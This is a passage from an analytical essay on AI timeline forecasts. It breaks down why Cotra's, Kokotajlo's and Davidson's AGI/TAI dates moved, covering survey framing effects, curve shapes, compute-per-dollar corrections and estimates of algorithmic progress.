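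Older forecasts are even less consistent. In Lifland's record of Kokotajlo's AGI medians, the median falls from 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. The earlier figure is Lifland's rough guess at the median implied by a 40% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. The later one comes from a remark that put Kokotajlo's odds of "the point of no return" happening by 2030 at about even. It's impossible to say how much of the twenty-year drop reflects a change of mind about AGI.

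### One survey, two medians

An October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers found a far larger gap between two milestones that sound almost the same (Grace, Sandkühler et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. The survey instructed both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption.

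The AI Futures Project cited this 69-year difference as a case of two definitions, but the definitions alone don't seem to justify it. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than humans should be able to do every occupation too, or come close. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, and point to two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That exercise may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases.

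The gap may therefore combine the effects of a different target, a different condition and the order of the questions. A survey has no equations to rerun, but a future survey could separate these causes by stating the same assumption in both questions and randomizing their order.

The format of the question also mattered. Half the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of the milestone. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines outperforming humans at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents were asked for years and 34 years away when they were asked for probabilities. That difference is larger than the survey's main revision, from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. The revision still looks sound, because both surveys combined the two formats and even the 34-year figure was shorter than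 the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

The forecast for occupations also moved earlier between the two surveys, from 2164 to 2116. But someone who compared the 2022 figure for tasks with the 2023 figure for occupations would mistakenly find a delay of 56 years.

### The shape of a curve

The AI Futures Model has a single setting for whether time horizons grow exponentially or superexponentially. It specifies how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. To see what this does, suppose effective compute grows steadily, the first doubling takes time *d* and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the last. Then *n* doublings take

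*d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)*

or simply *n × d* when *r* is 1, the exponential case. Take a first doubling of 5.5 months and a requirement of 15 doublings, which is a 33,000-fold increase. The wait is 3.6 years if *r* is 0.9, 6.4 years if it is 0.99 and 6.9 years if it is 1. The date changes smoothly as *r* approaches 1, so by the test this is a parameter change.

The curve's implications for AI change abruptly when *r* reaches 1. When *r* is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a total of *d* ÷ (1 − *r*), or 55 months if *r* is 0.9, after which the horizon is infinite. The horizon stays finite forever if *r* is exactly 1.

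This difference undermines Kokotajlo's test of a pure exponential. Switching to an exponential moved his date for AC five years later, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, in line with the recent trend, the date came back to 2030. But he doubted that he should have kept his other inputs the same. On what the AI Futures Project calls the natural reading, an AI's horizon is the task length above which a company would do better to hire a human. An AI that beats humans at every length of task would then have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. A forecaster who insists on an exponential must therefore mean something else by "horizon", and must re-estimate the horizon an AC would need.

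A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* raised a related objection. If new evidence favours a superexponential trend over an exponential one, AI should reach the required time horizon at a lower level of effective compute. That means AI will score well on the time-horizon measure sooner, but not necessarily that less compute is enough to replace a company's coders. The commenter concluded that the compute requirement for replacing coders should fall by less than it does in the model, unless it moves perfectly in step with the compute needed to reach the horizon. One of the developers replied that a very long horizon is itself direct evidence that an AI can replace coders. That reply is reasonable if the required horizon was a considered judgement about such an AI, but much weaker if the forecaster chose it with a different curve in mind.

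An attribution should therefore treat the curve shape and the required horizon as a single input. Kokotajlo's figures would not support a finer division anyway. He gave dates for the old inputs, for the exponential alone and for the exponential with faster doubling, but not for faster doubling on the original superexponential curve. Without that fourth date, nobody can calculate how the change in curve and the change in doubling time interact.

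### Whether the distinction is only a convention

The group's April 2025 model treated the two curve shapes as alternatives. With Lifland's median inputs, it gave January 2027 for SC on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential. A forecaster who came to doubt superexponential growth would have had to change formulas in that model, but would only have to move a slider in its successor. One objection to the whole scheme is that any structural change can be written as a parameter change. A modeller can multiply the new part of an equation by a switch, *s*, that is 0 in the old version and 1 in the new one. The AI Futures Project's website already has checkboxes that turn some features of the model off.

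The objection is right about the arithmetic, since a Shapley value can treat a switch like any other input if the model runs with the switch in either position. The distinction still matters for judging the old forecast, because a simulation explores only the possibilities its builder included. The December 2025 model drew the doubling time from a distribution, so its runs already included doublings faster than the median estimate. The *AI 2027* model implicitly assumed that improvements in software efficiency do not get harder to find. Its builders later wrote that they had not realised they were assuming this, so none of their simulations could have tested it. Forecasters should expect parameter changes within the old range, but a structural change can show that the range was too narrow.

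Lifland had tried to allow for this by judgement. In April 2025 he set his median for SC at 2030, although his preferred version of the model gave December 2028, partly because the model might contain mistakes he didn't know about. He later wrote that 2030 looked more accurate.

Milestones can look like parameters too, because a model may represent AC only by a required time horizon. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one, at 80% reliability, after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He could have made the same edit and got the same new date if he had instead decided to apply the name AC to a weaker AI. But future AI systems could show that he is wrong about the horizon an AC needs, while they couldn't show that he is wrong about what he chooses to call an AC. Whether two forecasts share a milestone therefore depends on whether the same event would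 settle both, however the modeller writes the equations.

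## Cotra's 2022 revision from about 2050 to about 2040

Ajeya Cotra's 2022 revision combined new input values, a change to the structure of her model and a lower threshold for calling AI "transformative". She had done most of the work on her biological anchors report between May 2019 and July 2020, and its results roughly matched her view at the time. In August 2022 she published new probabilities for transformative AI (TAI) with a ranked list of reasons for the change. She called the numbers volatile and did not estimate how many years any of the reasons accounted for. A partial attribution is still possible because she described some of the reasons in enough detail to calculate how many years they could account for.

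### The old and new distributions

| Chance that TAI has arrived | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 | 6 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 | 6 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 | 10 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 | 14 |

The later parts of the distribution moved furthest, so "ten years earlier" describes only the median. The old median also has more than one published value. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives 2052, the year the report's model reached 50%. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the model gave a 46% chance by 2050, while Cotra's own median was 2050. Measured from the model's median, the revision is therefore twelve years instead of ten.

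Cotra measured the size of her revision at 2036, where her probability rose from 15% to 35%. She converted both figures to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and took the ratio:

*(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) = 3.05*

This likelihood ratio means that what she had observed and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. For arrival by 2050, her probability rose from 50% to 60%, so the ratio is only 1.5.

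The factor of three probably overstates the evidence. Treating it as a likelihood ratio requires both probabilities to refer to the same event, but Cotra had also lowered the bar for TAI, which makes TAI by 2036 more likely even without new evidence. The passage of time hardly matters. If her 2020 forecast had included a 2% chance of TAI by 2022, two uneventful years would have moved the median only about six months later.

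### What an AI would need to do

Cotra listed seven reasons for earlier dates, roughly in order of importance.

| Rank | Reason | Input it changes | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automating AI research is enough | Model size and effective horizon length | Partly milestone, partly parameter |
| 2 | The AI need not learn new skills efficiently | Effective horizon length | Parameter |
| 3 | A scaled-up language model might be enough | Weights on different compute requirements | Parameter |
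| 4 | Spending and research respond to AI's success | Growth of spending, chips and algorithms | Structural |
| 5 | Deep learning has kept scaling | Chance that 2020 methods are enough | Parameter |
| 6 | Benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected | None in the model | Judgement |
| 7 | Computation was cheaper in 2020 than she had assumed | Starting computation per dollar | Parameter |

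In 2020 Cotra pictured an AI that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of machine-learning research and engineering, because AIs that could do this work would soon build the AI scientists. One field should be easier to automate than all of them, so a smaller model might suffice. She also expected AI research to require less training on long tasks than other sciences.

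She gave a deliberately oversimplified example. Suppose human researchers would need ten years from some starting date to build an AI scientist. If they had AI developers that made AI research ten times faster from that date, they would need only one year.

Whether this counts as a milestone redefinition depends on what "TAI" means. If it means the faster economic growth that Cotra described in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), both forecasts are about the same event, and she changed only her estimate of the AI needed to cause it. But her model dates TAI to when someone can afford to train the required AI, and in 2022 she lowered the capability required. In her example, the forecast date moves from year ten, when humans working alone would finish the AI scientist, to year zero, when the AI developers appear. Nine of those ten years come from her changed view of how soon the AI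 scientist arrives, which is now year one. The remaining year comes from forecasting the arrival of the AI developers instead.

Cotra's second reason concerned how AI systems learn. She had thought that a transformative AI might have to master unfamiliar skills as quickly as people do. Developers might then have to train it on many examples of learning something hard, such as a new kind of mathematics, each of which would take a long time to finish. That possibility had raised her median for the effective horizon length to several hours of the AI's own experience.

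By 2022, Cotra had seen little evidence that such training had become cheaper, but she now doubted that the first transformative systems would need it. An AI that writes code can learn from everything programmers have published, companies' private code, and even recordings of engineers' keystrokes. Most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and laboratory work behind it.

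Cutting the horizon from three hours to half a minute would lower the compute requirement by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the average rate Astral Codex Ten gives for the early models, the requirement would be met about four and a half years sooner. The effect on Cotra's median would be smaller, because she spread her probability over several anchors and already gave some weight to short horizons.

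However, efficient learning is unnecessary mainly because the AI only has to automate AI research. An AI that had to do all of science might still need it. Removing the lower bar would therefore also remove much of the case for the shorter horizon, so an attribution should group the two together.

In 2022 Cotra put significant weight on a language-model anchor, which estimates the computation needed to scale a pure language model up to roughly the size of a brain. Such a model has an effective horizon of about one second. Her shortest neural-network anchor had assumed a horizon of between 1 and about 1,000 seconds, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with an average of about 32. The language-model anchor allowed developers to refine the model afterwards by trial and error, as long as this took far less data than the original training.

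Going from 32 seconds to 1 second lowers the requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 2.7 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, but only for the share of probability that Cotra moved. She described the change as a new anchor, but it counts as a parameter change because one second was already at the edge of the old range, and a modeller could get much the same result by giving that edge more weight.

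### Growth, scaling and benchmarks

Cotra's fourth reason for the revision was that AI's own success would affect growth in spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Profitable AI systems should attract more investment in chips and research, and systems short of TAI might automate part of AI research. This is a structural change, because her 2020 model extended past trends and none of its growth rates depended on what AI could already do.

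Cotra credited the researcher Carl Shulman with raising the point and Tom Davidson with working it out. According to an Astral Codex Ten post quoted on an unofficial wiki's *Ajeya Cotra* page, she moved to 2040 partly because she had read Davidson's framework. Her move and the ten-year gap between Davidson's model and hers therefore draw on the same argument, so they aren't two independent reasons to expect TAI earlier.

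Cotra also became slightly more confident that developers could reach TAI by scaling up the methods of 2020 with a large but not astronomical amount of computation, because deep learning had not stalled in the two years since. The 2020 model had assumed an 80% chance that scaling would be enough. If this chance multiplies the whole forecast, raising it from 80% to 85% would lift the probability for 2050 from 46% to about 49%. The model's probability rose by about two percentage points a year near 2050, so the change would move the forecast roughly a year and a half earlier.

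AI systems had also improved faster on some benchmarks than forecasters expected. Cotra counted this in favour of earlier dates but was unsure by how much. Her model compares AI systems with brains, so it is a poor guide to near-term benchmark scores. She said predicting them was like guessing how well a mouse would program if breeders had selected mice for programming over thousands of years. No input in the model corresponds to a benchmark score, so the faster progress could affect only her all-things-considered forecast.

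None of the seven reasons simply raises the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which Astral Codex Ten later identified as her largest error.

### The tenfold correction

The reason Cotra ranked last is the easiest to calculate. She had estimated that one dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and found three mistakes in that figure:

- She had used Nvidia's V100 chip, released in 2018, as her reference. The A100, which came out in late 2020, gave two to three times as much computation per dollar.
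- She had used the public rental price of about $1 an hour, but large companies paid two to three times less.
- She had assumed that developers used a third of a chip's theoretical speed, and they had since reached about half.

Cotra used 2.5 for each of the two ranges and multiplied 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 to get nearly 10 (about 9.4). She did not change the growth rate, so computation per dollar still doubled every 2.5 years, but from a higher starting point.

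How many years does a factor of 9.4 save? It equals 3.2 doublings. Better chips alone would need about eight years to provide them. But the compute available to a training run also grows through spending and algorithms, so the model would have made up the same factor sooner. The saving in years is

*years saved = log₂(9.4) ÷ doublings of effective compute per year*

At 3.6-fold growth a year, or 1.85 doublings, the answer is only 1.7 years. That growth rate is an average over the whole forecast, and growth in Cotra's model slows over time. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double about every six months until it reached $1 billion in 2025. After that, the doubling time is 2.5 years, according to Hadshar. Spending would eventually reach a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP and then grow by 3% a year. Cotra also assumed that algorithmic progress would halve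 the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, and the calculation below uses 2.5 years.

| Point in the forecast | Growth of effective compute | Years saved |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 7-fold a year | 1.2 |
| After 2025, before spending reaches its ceiling | 2.3-fold a year | 2.7 |
| After spending reaches its ceiling | 1.8-fold a year | 3.8 |
| Chips alone, for comparison | 1.3-fold a year | 8.1 |

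The correction raises available compute by the same factor in every year, so it saves more time when compute is growing slowly. Developers would meet a low requirement, one they would otherwise meet in 2024, about a year sooner. They would meet a high requirement, one they would otherwise meet after the spending boom, almost four years sooner. Under the old growth assumptions, dates around the old and new medians move about three or four years earlier.

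A shift of 2.7 years is a lot for the last item on a list ordered by importance. If each of the other six reasons were worth at least as much, the total would be at least 19 years, almost twice the actual revision. But the order was only rough, and the reasons overlap. AI's effect on spending and research speeds up growth, which makes the correction worth fewer years. At 3.6-fold growth, seven reasons worth 1.7 years each would add up to 12 years, which is close to the actual revision after subtracting something for the reasons for later dates. Cotra may also have judged the correction to be worth less than her model implied.

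The correction seems to have been in the right direction. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, to predict several quantities in Cotra's model. Their median forecast for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, while Cotra's corrected figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸. According to Hadshar, Epoch's estimate of the current value was already high enough by 2023 to guarantee that Cotra would be closer than the superforecasters.

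In the same exercise, the growth rates mattered much more than the starting point. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, against 2.5 years for both in Cotra's model. With their median answers as inputs, the model's chance of affordable TAI by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the implied median moved to about 2090, mostly because of those two rates. The superforecasters did not accept the rest of the model. They gave TAI by 2070 a probability of under 4%, though the question they answered was about 15% annual economic growth.

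### Reasons for later dates

Cotra also gave reasons for later dates, which she considered much weaker. Technology companies had lost much of their market value, which made a billion-dollar training run by 2025 look a little less likely. This is a parameter change, and it partly offsets the correction to computation per dollar. If spending reached $1 billion one year later than she had assumed, while doubling every six months, the largest run in 2025 would have a quarter of the computation she had assumed.

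She was also surprised that companies had not sold more language-model products with reliable value beyond novelty. Either the models were less impressive than they had seemed, or turning ability into economic effects was harder than she had thought. The model has no separate input for this evidence or for the benchmark results. One commenter suggested that large companies were instead holding products back for fear of a public-relations disaster.

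Some arguments for very early dates still did not persuade her. She did not expect a sudden jump in ability from discovering some "deep core of intelligence", and she gave only about a 15% chance that training TAI would cost less than $10 billion. She also thought social pressures might be biasing her in either direction.

Her most disputed reason for later dates was the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its language model Chinchilla. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates an AI's performance to its size and training data. Cotra's report had assumed that the data needed to train a model with N parameters grows as N^0.8. DeepMind found that developers make the best use of their computation when data grows in proportion to N. If both rules require the same data for one model, then for a model a thousand times larger, the old rule requires about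 250 times as much data and the new one 1,000 times as much. Training computation is proportional to size times data, so the new rule requires about four times as much computation as the old one, which delays arrival by about a year if the computation used in training grows 3.6-fold a year.

A commenter objected that this gets the direction wrong. Developers could still train models the old way and get the same results as before, so a more efficient method can only bring TAI closer. Another replied that the answer depends on what the forecaster holds fixed:

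- If TAI needs a model of a given size, trained in the most efficient way, Chinchilla raises the amount of data required and delays TAI.
- If TAI needs a given level of performance, Chinchilla lets developers reach it with less computation and brings TAI closer.

Cotra's model uses a fixed network size derived from the brain, so her conclusion follows from her model. The objector accepted this but asked why anyone should fix the size. Other commenters added that animals can't easily get more training data, since that would take longer lives or faster neurons. Evolution may therefore have made brains larger than they would need to be with unlimited data, and a much smaller artificial network with more data might match them. One reader disagreed, arguing that a larger network learns faster from each new example and that this is the kind of intelligence that matters.

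The objection seems right about the method, because an extra option can't raise the minimum computation needed. Chinchilla supports a later date only if it also shows that a brain-sized network trained on the old amount of data would perform worse than Cotra had expected. It doesn't show this directly, because it concerns how to divide computation between network size and data, not what performance counts as transformative. Chinchilla could also delay TAI if text runs out. One commenter compared an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of publicly available text with the 22 trillion data points in the median case of Cotra's report. Her model includes no limit on available data, so adding one would be a structural change.

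### Objections to the new curve

Readers also noticed that Cotra's probabilities rise unevenly: by 5 percentage points from 2026 to 2030, 20 from 2030 to 2036, 15 from 2036 to 2040, and only 10 from 2040 to 2050. One reader thought the slow rise before 2030 would disappear if she moved her 10% date from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. Another objected to the slowdown after 2040. If TAI has not arrived by 2036, her figures imply a 23% chance that it arrives in the next four years. If it has not arrived by 2040, they imply only a 20% chance that it arrives in the next ten.

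Cotra replied that she would probably change some of the numbers if she thought about them longer, but defended the curve's general shape. She argued that spending was rising quickly because it had started from a low level, and that each large increase brought another chance of TAI. If the boom had not produced TAI by the 2040s or 2050s, companies would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep multiplying that amount. A follow-up comment pointed out that a sharp bend at 2040 requires confidence that spending slows at about that date, and that uncertainty about the date would smooth the curve.

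The bend also makes her median unusually sensitive to reductions in probability. If the probability rises evenly between her published dates, lowering the whole curve by five percentage points would move the median from 2040 to 2045, but raising it by five points would bring the median forward only to late 2038. A reason that adds five points could therefore account for five years of the revision or for little more than one, depending on whether the modeller removes it from the final forecast or adds it to that forecast.

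Another objection concerned Cotra's most important reason, her assumption that AI developers could speed up AI progress many times over. One reader doubted that a shortage of human labour was holding research back, since even small experiments need computation and work at the largest scale needs a great deal. The reader cited MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks on which AI had beaten forecasters' expectations, where the leading results came from fairly simple methods combined with massive computation.

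In Cotra's example, AI developers cut ten years of research to one. But if researchers would have spent half of those ten years waiting for computers, doing the other half ten times faster would still leave five and a half years. The objection therefore weakens the case for the lower bar and for the feedback from automated research, but it does not affect the correction to computation per dollar.

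### Cotra's later forecasts

In a later forum exchange, Cotra said her forecast was about a year later than that of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, at the 25% point and one or two years later at the median. A reader worked out that this meant a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032. That median is eight or nine years earlier than 2040, but it is for a milestone substantially weaker than TAI. One participant put the two milestones about two years apart in their own forecast. If the same holds for Cotra, her TAI median had moved six or seven years earlier. Because she stated her forecast relative to Greenblatt's, the change can't be divided among inputs using these figures.

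The same reader calculated that her 2020 model gave only a 5.2% chance by 2028 and 9–11% by 2031 or 2032, about a fifth of her new probabilities. In odds, which Cotra used in 2022, the increase is a factor of six for 2028 and eight to ten for the later dates. The change looks larger than it was because the new probabilities are for a weaker milestone. But it also looks smaller than it was because the old model dated TAI by when someone could afford to train it, which comes before anyone has done so.

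Cotra's two forecasts from early 2026 give probabilities for particular years instead of a median. In January, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. She meant that if the leading company dismissed its entire technical staff, progress would slow by less than 25%. She gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the leading human expert in every field.

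In March 2026, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecast for software engineering was already much too low. She had expected the longest time horizon METR measured at 50% success to grow from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of 2026. In February, METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In early March, it corrected a modelling error and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

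This time she could trace the error to her rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which was based on the trend since 2019. It gave 20 hours, and she had raised that slightly. The trend since 2024, a doubling about every four months, would have given 43 hours, and the trend within 2025 alone would have given 54. Her new guess was more than 100 hours. She also suspected that very long projects break down into shorter pieces that teams of AI agents can share, in which case the horizon for a single worker could start growing even faster.

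Cotra's probability for automated AI research stayed at about 10%. Other forecasters told her after January that the figure seemed a bit high, but the new results persuaded her that it was about right. She still thought AI systems lagged behind human researchers in research judgement and creativity, and considered full automation much more likely within three to five years than in 2026.

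## Faster algorithmic progress and higher spending

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* who writes Astral Codex Ten, concluded in a 2026 retrospective that Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. An error in a growth rate can make a forecast much less accurate because it compounds, whereas an error in the compute requirement shifts the date once.

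Alexander puts the growth of effective compute at 3.6-fold a year in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts and at 10.7-fold in Epoch's data. A forecaster who uses the lower figure underestimates effective compute by a factor of 3 after one year, about 230 after five years and more than 50,000 after ten. A requirement that is ten times too high stays ten times too high. At 3.6-fold growth it delays the forecast by 1.8 years, however distant the date. The delay from a growth error depends on how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) remain:

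*delay = distance ÷ assumed growth − distance ÷ actual growth*

When growth is measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, the growth error delays the forecast by 3.3 years if the requirement is 4 OOMs away and by about ten years if it is 12 OOMs away. An error in the requirement can have as large an effect. Estimates of the requirement differ by many OOMs, and one that is 5.5 OOMs too high also delays the forecast by ten years.

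### Assumed and measured growth

The table compares Cotra's assumptions with the Epoch figures that John Crox used in 2025 to update Davidson's model, and with the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Each number is a yearly growth factor.

| Input | Cotra, until 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Epoch figures used by Crox | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
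| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.35–1.6 | 1.49 |
| Length of the run | constant | constant | about 1.2 | counted in spending |
| Physical computation | 5.3 | 1.7 | 4–5 | 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3 | not listed |
| Effective compute | 7 | 2.3 | about 12 | not listed |

Cotra's assumption about physical computation up to 2025 was almost exactly right. Spending grew a little more slowly than she expected and chips improved a little faster, so the two errors nearly cancelled. But she wrongly expected the spending boom to end in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's total spending on computation was still growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold.

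The length of a training run is a separate input only if "spending" means the price of the chips, because a longer run then gets more computation from the same money. If "spending" means the cost of using the chips during the run, a longer run costs more, and a modeller who adds a factor for length counts it twice. Epoch's newest figures for spending and computation per dollar multiply to 5.2, which already accounts for all the growth in physical computation.

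In Alexander's version of the comparison, Cotra and Davidson assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6x a year, while Epoch measured 3.6x a year for physical computation alone. Cotra and Davidson assumed 1.3x a year for algorithms, which leaves 2.8x (3.6 / 1.3) for physical computation. Their forecasts were therefore too low by 0.11 OOMs a year on physical computation and by 0.36 on algorithms. By this count, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error in the growth rate.

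### Six image classifiers

Cotra wrote in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. According to Astral Codex Ten, she relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much computation each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The 2019 network needed one forty-fourth as much as AlexNet. The computation required halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year.

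Cotra then assumed slower progress than this, with a halving time of 2 to 3.5 years. She reasoned that large groups of researchers had optimised their networks for this one benchmark, while nobody could yet optimise directly for transformative AI, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her adjustment lowered the rate from 1.7-fold to about 1.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, it explains just under a third of the gap between her figure and Epoch's threefold rate, and the data she started from explains the rest.

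Alexander attributes the low figure to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard targets. Image recognition itself doesn't explain the low figure, though. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used about a hundred image-recognition models and found that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling computation every nine months, or 2.5-fold progress a year. The 95% confidence interval for that doubling time, 4 to 25 months, includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. With only six networks and one old target, Cotra had little chance of distinguishing 1.7-fold progress from 2.5-fold.

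### The dispute over the threefold rate

The threefold rate is uncertain too. It comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that, with updated data, the study's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The essay's own best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Unlike the older study's estimate, this guess includes post-training, the stage in which developers teach a language model to reason or follow instructions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on a single scale, has a main estimate of sixfold.

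Tenfold algorithmic progress and fivefold growth in physical computation would make effective compute grow 50-fold a year. Twelve OOMs would then take seven years, compared with almost twelve at Alexander's 10.7-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) settles on tenfold growth of effective compute and calls this conservative. That description is justified, because the paper also cites 4-fold growth in training computation and a 6-fold estimate for algorithms, which multiply to 24-fold.

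The highest published estimates measure progress in matching abilities that AI already has, but a timelines model needs the rate of progress toward new ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a level of ability that some AI has already reached and tracks the least training computation that any later model needed to match it. Across levels, that computation fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 60-fold. A developer can catch up with little training computation by distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's outputs. This requires the large model to exist already, so it does much less to bring forward the first AI that can do all of a researcher's work.

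Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the two kinds of progress using 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They found that algorithmic improvements shared across the field had multiplied effective compute by 7.5, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. But among the best models, 80–90% of performance came from training scale. That share is probably too high, because the data evidently left out the strongest early models, such as GPT-4. The best early model included was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and training compute at the top of the data grew about 5,000-fold in two years, far more than the 25-fold that fivefold annual growth would produce.

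Several estimates cluster near threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they don't measure the same thing. One is Epoch's figure for training computation, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which inferred algorithmic progress from the falling price of running openly available models.

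A more basic objection is that algorithmic progress may not have a single yearly rate. A transformer, the network design behind current language models, needs less training computation than the older LSTM design to reach the same performance. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the advantage was 6-fold for a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold for one of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage exceeds 20,000-fold. Developers therefore gained more efficiency from the transformer every time they built a larger model. A study of those years would record these gains as steady algorithmic progress, even though they came from a single invention.

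Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates that in those experiments, the improvements that work equally well at every scale amount to only about 1.1-fold a year. He gives this figure a weight of one sixth and averages it with estimates from language models, image recognition and the price of running models, which yields 2.5-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that the usual formula for effective compute is wrong, because past algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs. In the extreme case it considers, AI abilities eventually stop improving if developers stop adding computation.

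The evidence for this extreme is weak, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude further. Much of the measured progress may also come from better training data, which could help at any scale. But if even part of the gain depends on scale, algorithmic progress and spending are not separate inputs, and a slowdown in spending would also slow algorithmic progress. An attribution should then group them, as Crox did.

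### The compute requirement in Davidson's model

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy sets the requirement for AGI at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. An AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks would need 10³² FLOP, four orders of magnitude less, and one that could perform 1% would need 10³⁰ FLOP.

Davidson's estimate of four OOMs is a compromise between weak pieces of evidence. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests five OOMs. Differences in brain size and intelligence among people suggest about two. If the first fifth of tasks needs only short training episodes but the last ones need episodes lasting a month, the gap would exceed five. He considered anything from one to eight OOMs plausible.

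Using his best guesses for the remaining inputs, Davidson also found that a requirement of 10³³ FLOP gives full automation in 2038, 10³⁶ gives 2044 and 10³⁹ gives 2050, although he varied the gap along with the requirement. Each additional OOM therefore delays the date by about two years. In a separate set of simulations, lowering the median requirement by five OOMs moved the median date from 2043 to late 2033, again about two years per OOM.

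In Davidson's model, spending on AI grows faster after "wake-up", when companies and governments recognise how much advanced AI could be worth. He assumed this happens when AI can automate 6% of tasks. From then on, world spending on AI chips doubles every three years, and the share of chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap. He attributed about two of the ten years between his median and the biological anchors model's median to this faster growth in spending, and most of the rest to AI's help with research. He followed Cotra in assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, and called this conservative. He estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

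### Crox's recalculation

Crox changed two things in the interactive version of Davidson's model, which had originally given 2040 for full automation of the economy. That date came from a single run with the website's settings, whereas the better-known 2043 was the median of many simulations.

He first changed the growth assumptions. He raised the growth of physical computation to Epoch's figure of 4- to 5-fold a year, mainly by letting the share of chips used for AI training rise faster. For algorithms, he kept Davidson's assumption that each doubling of research effort yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, but raised the growth of research effort to 2.4-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency therefore grows about threefold a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). These changes alone moved the projected date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

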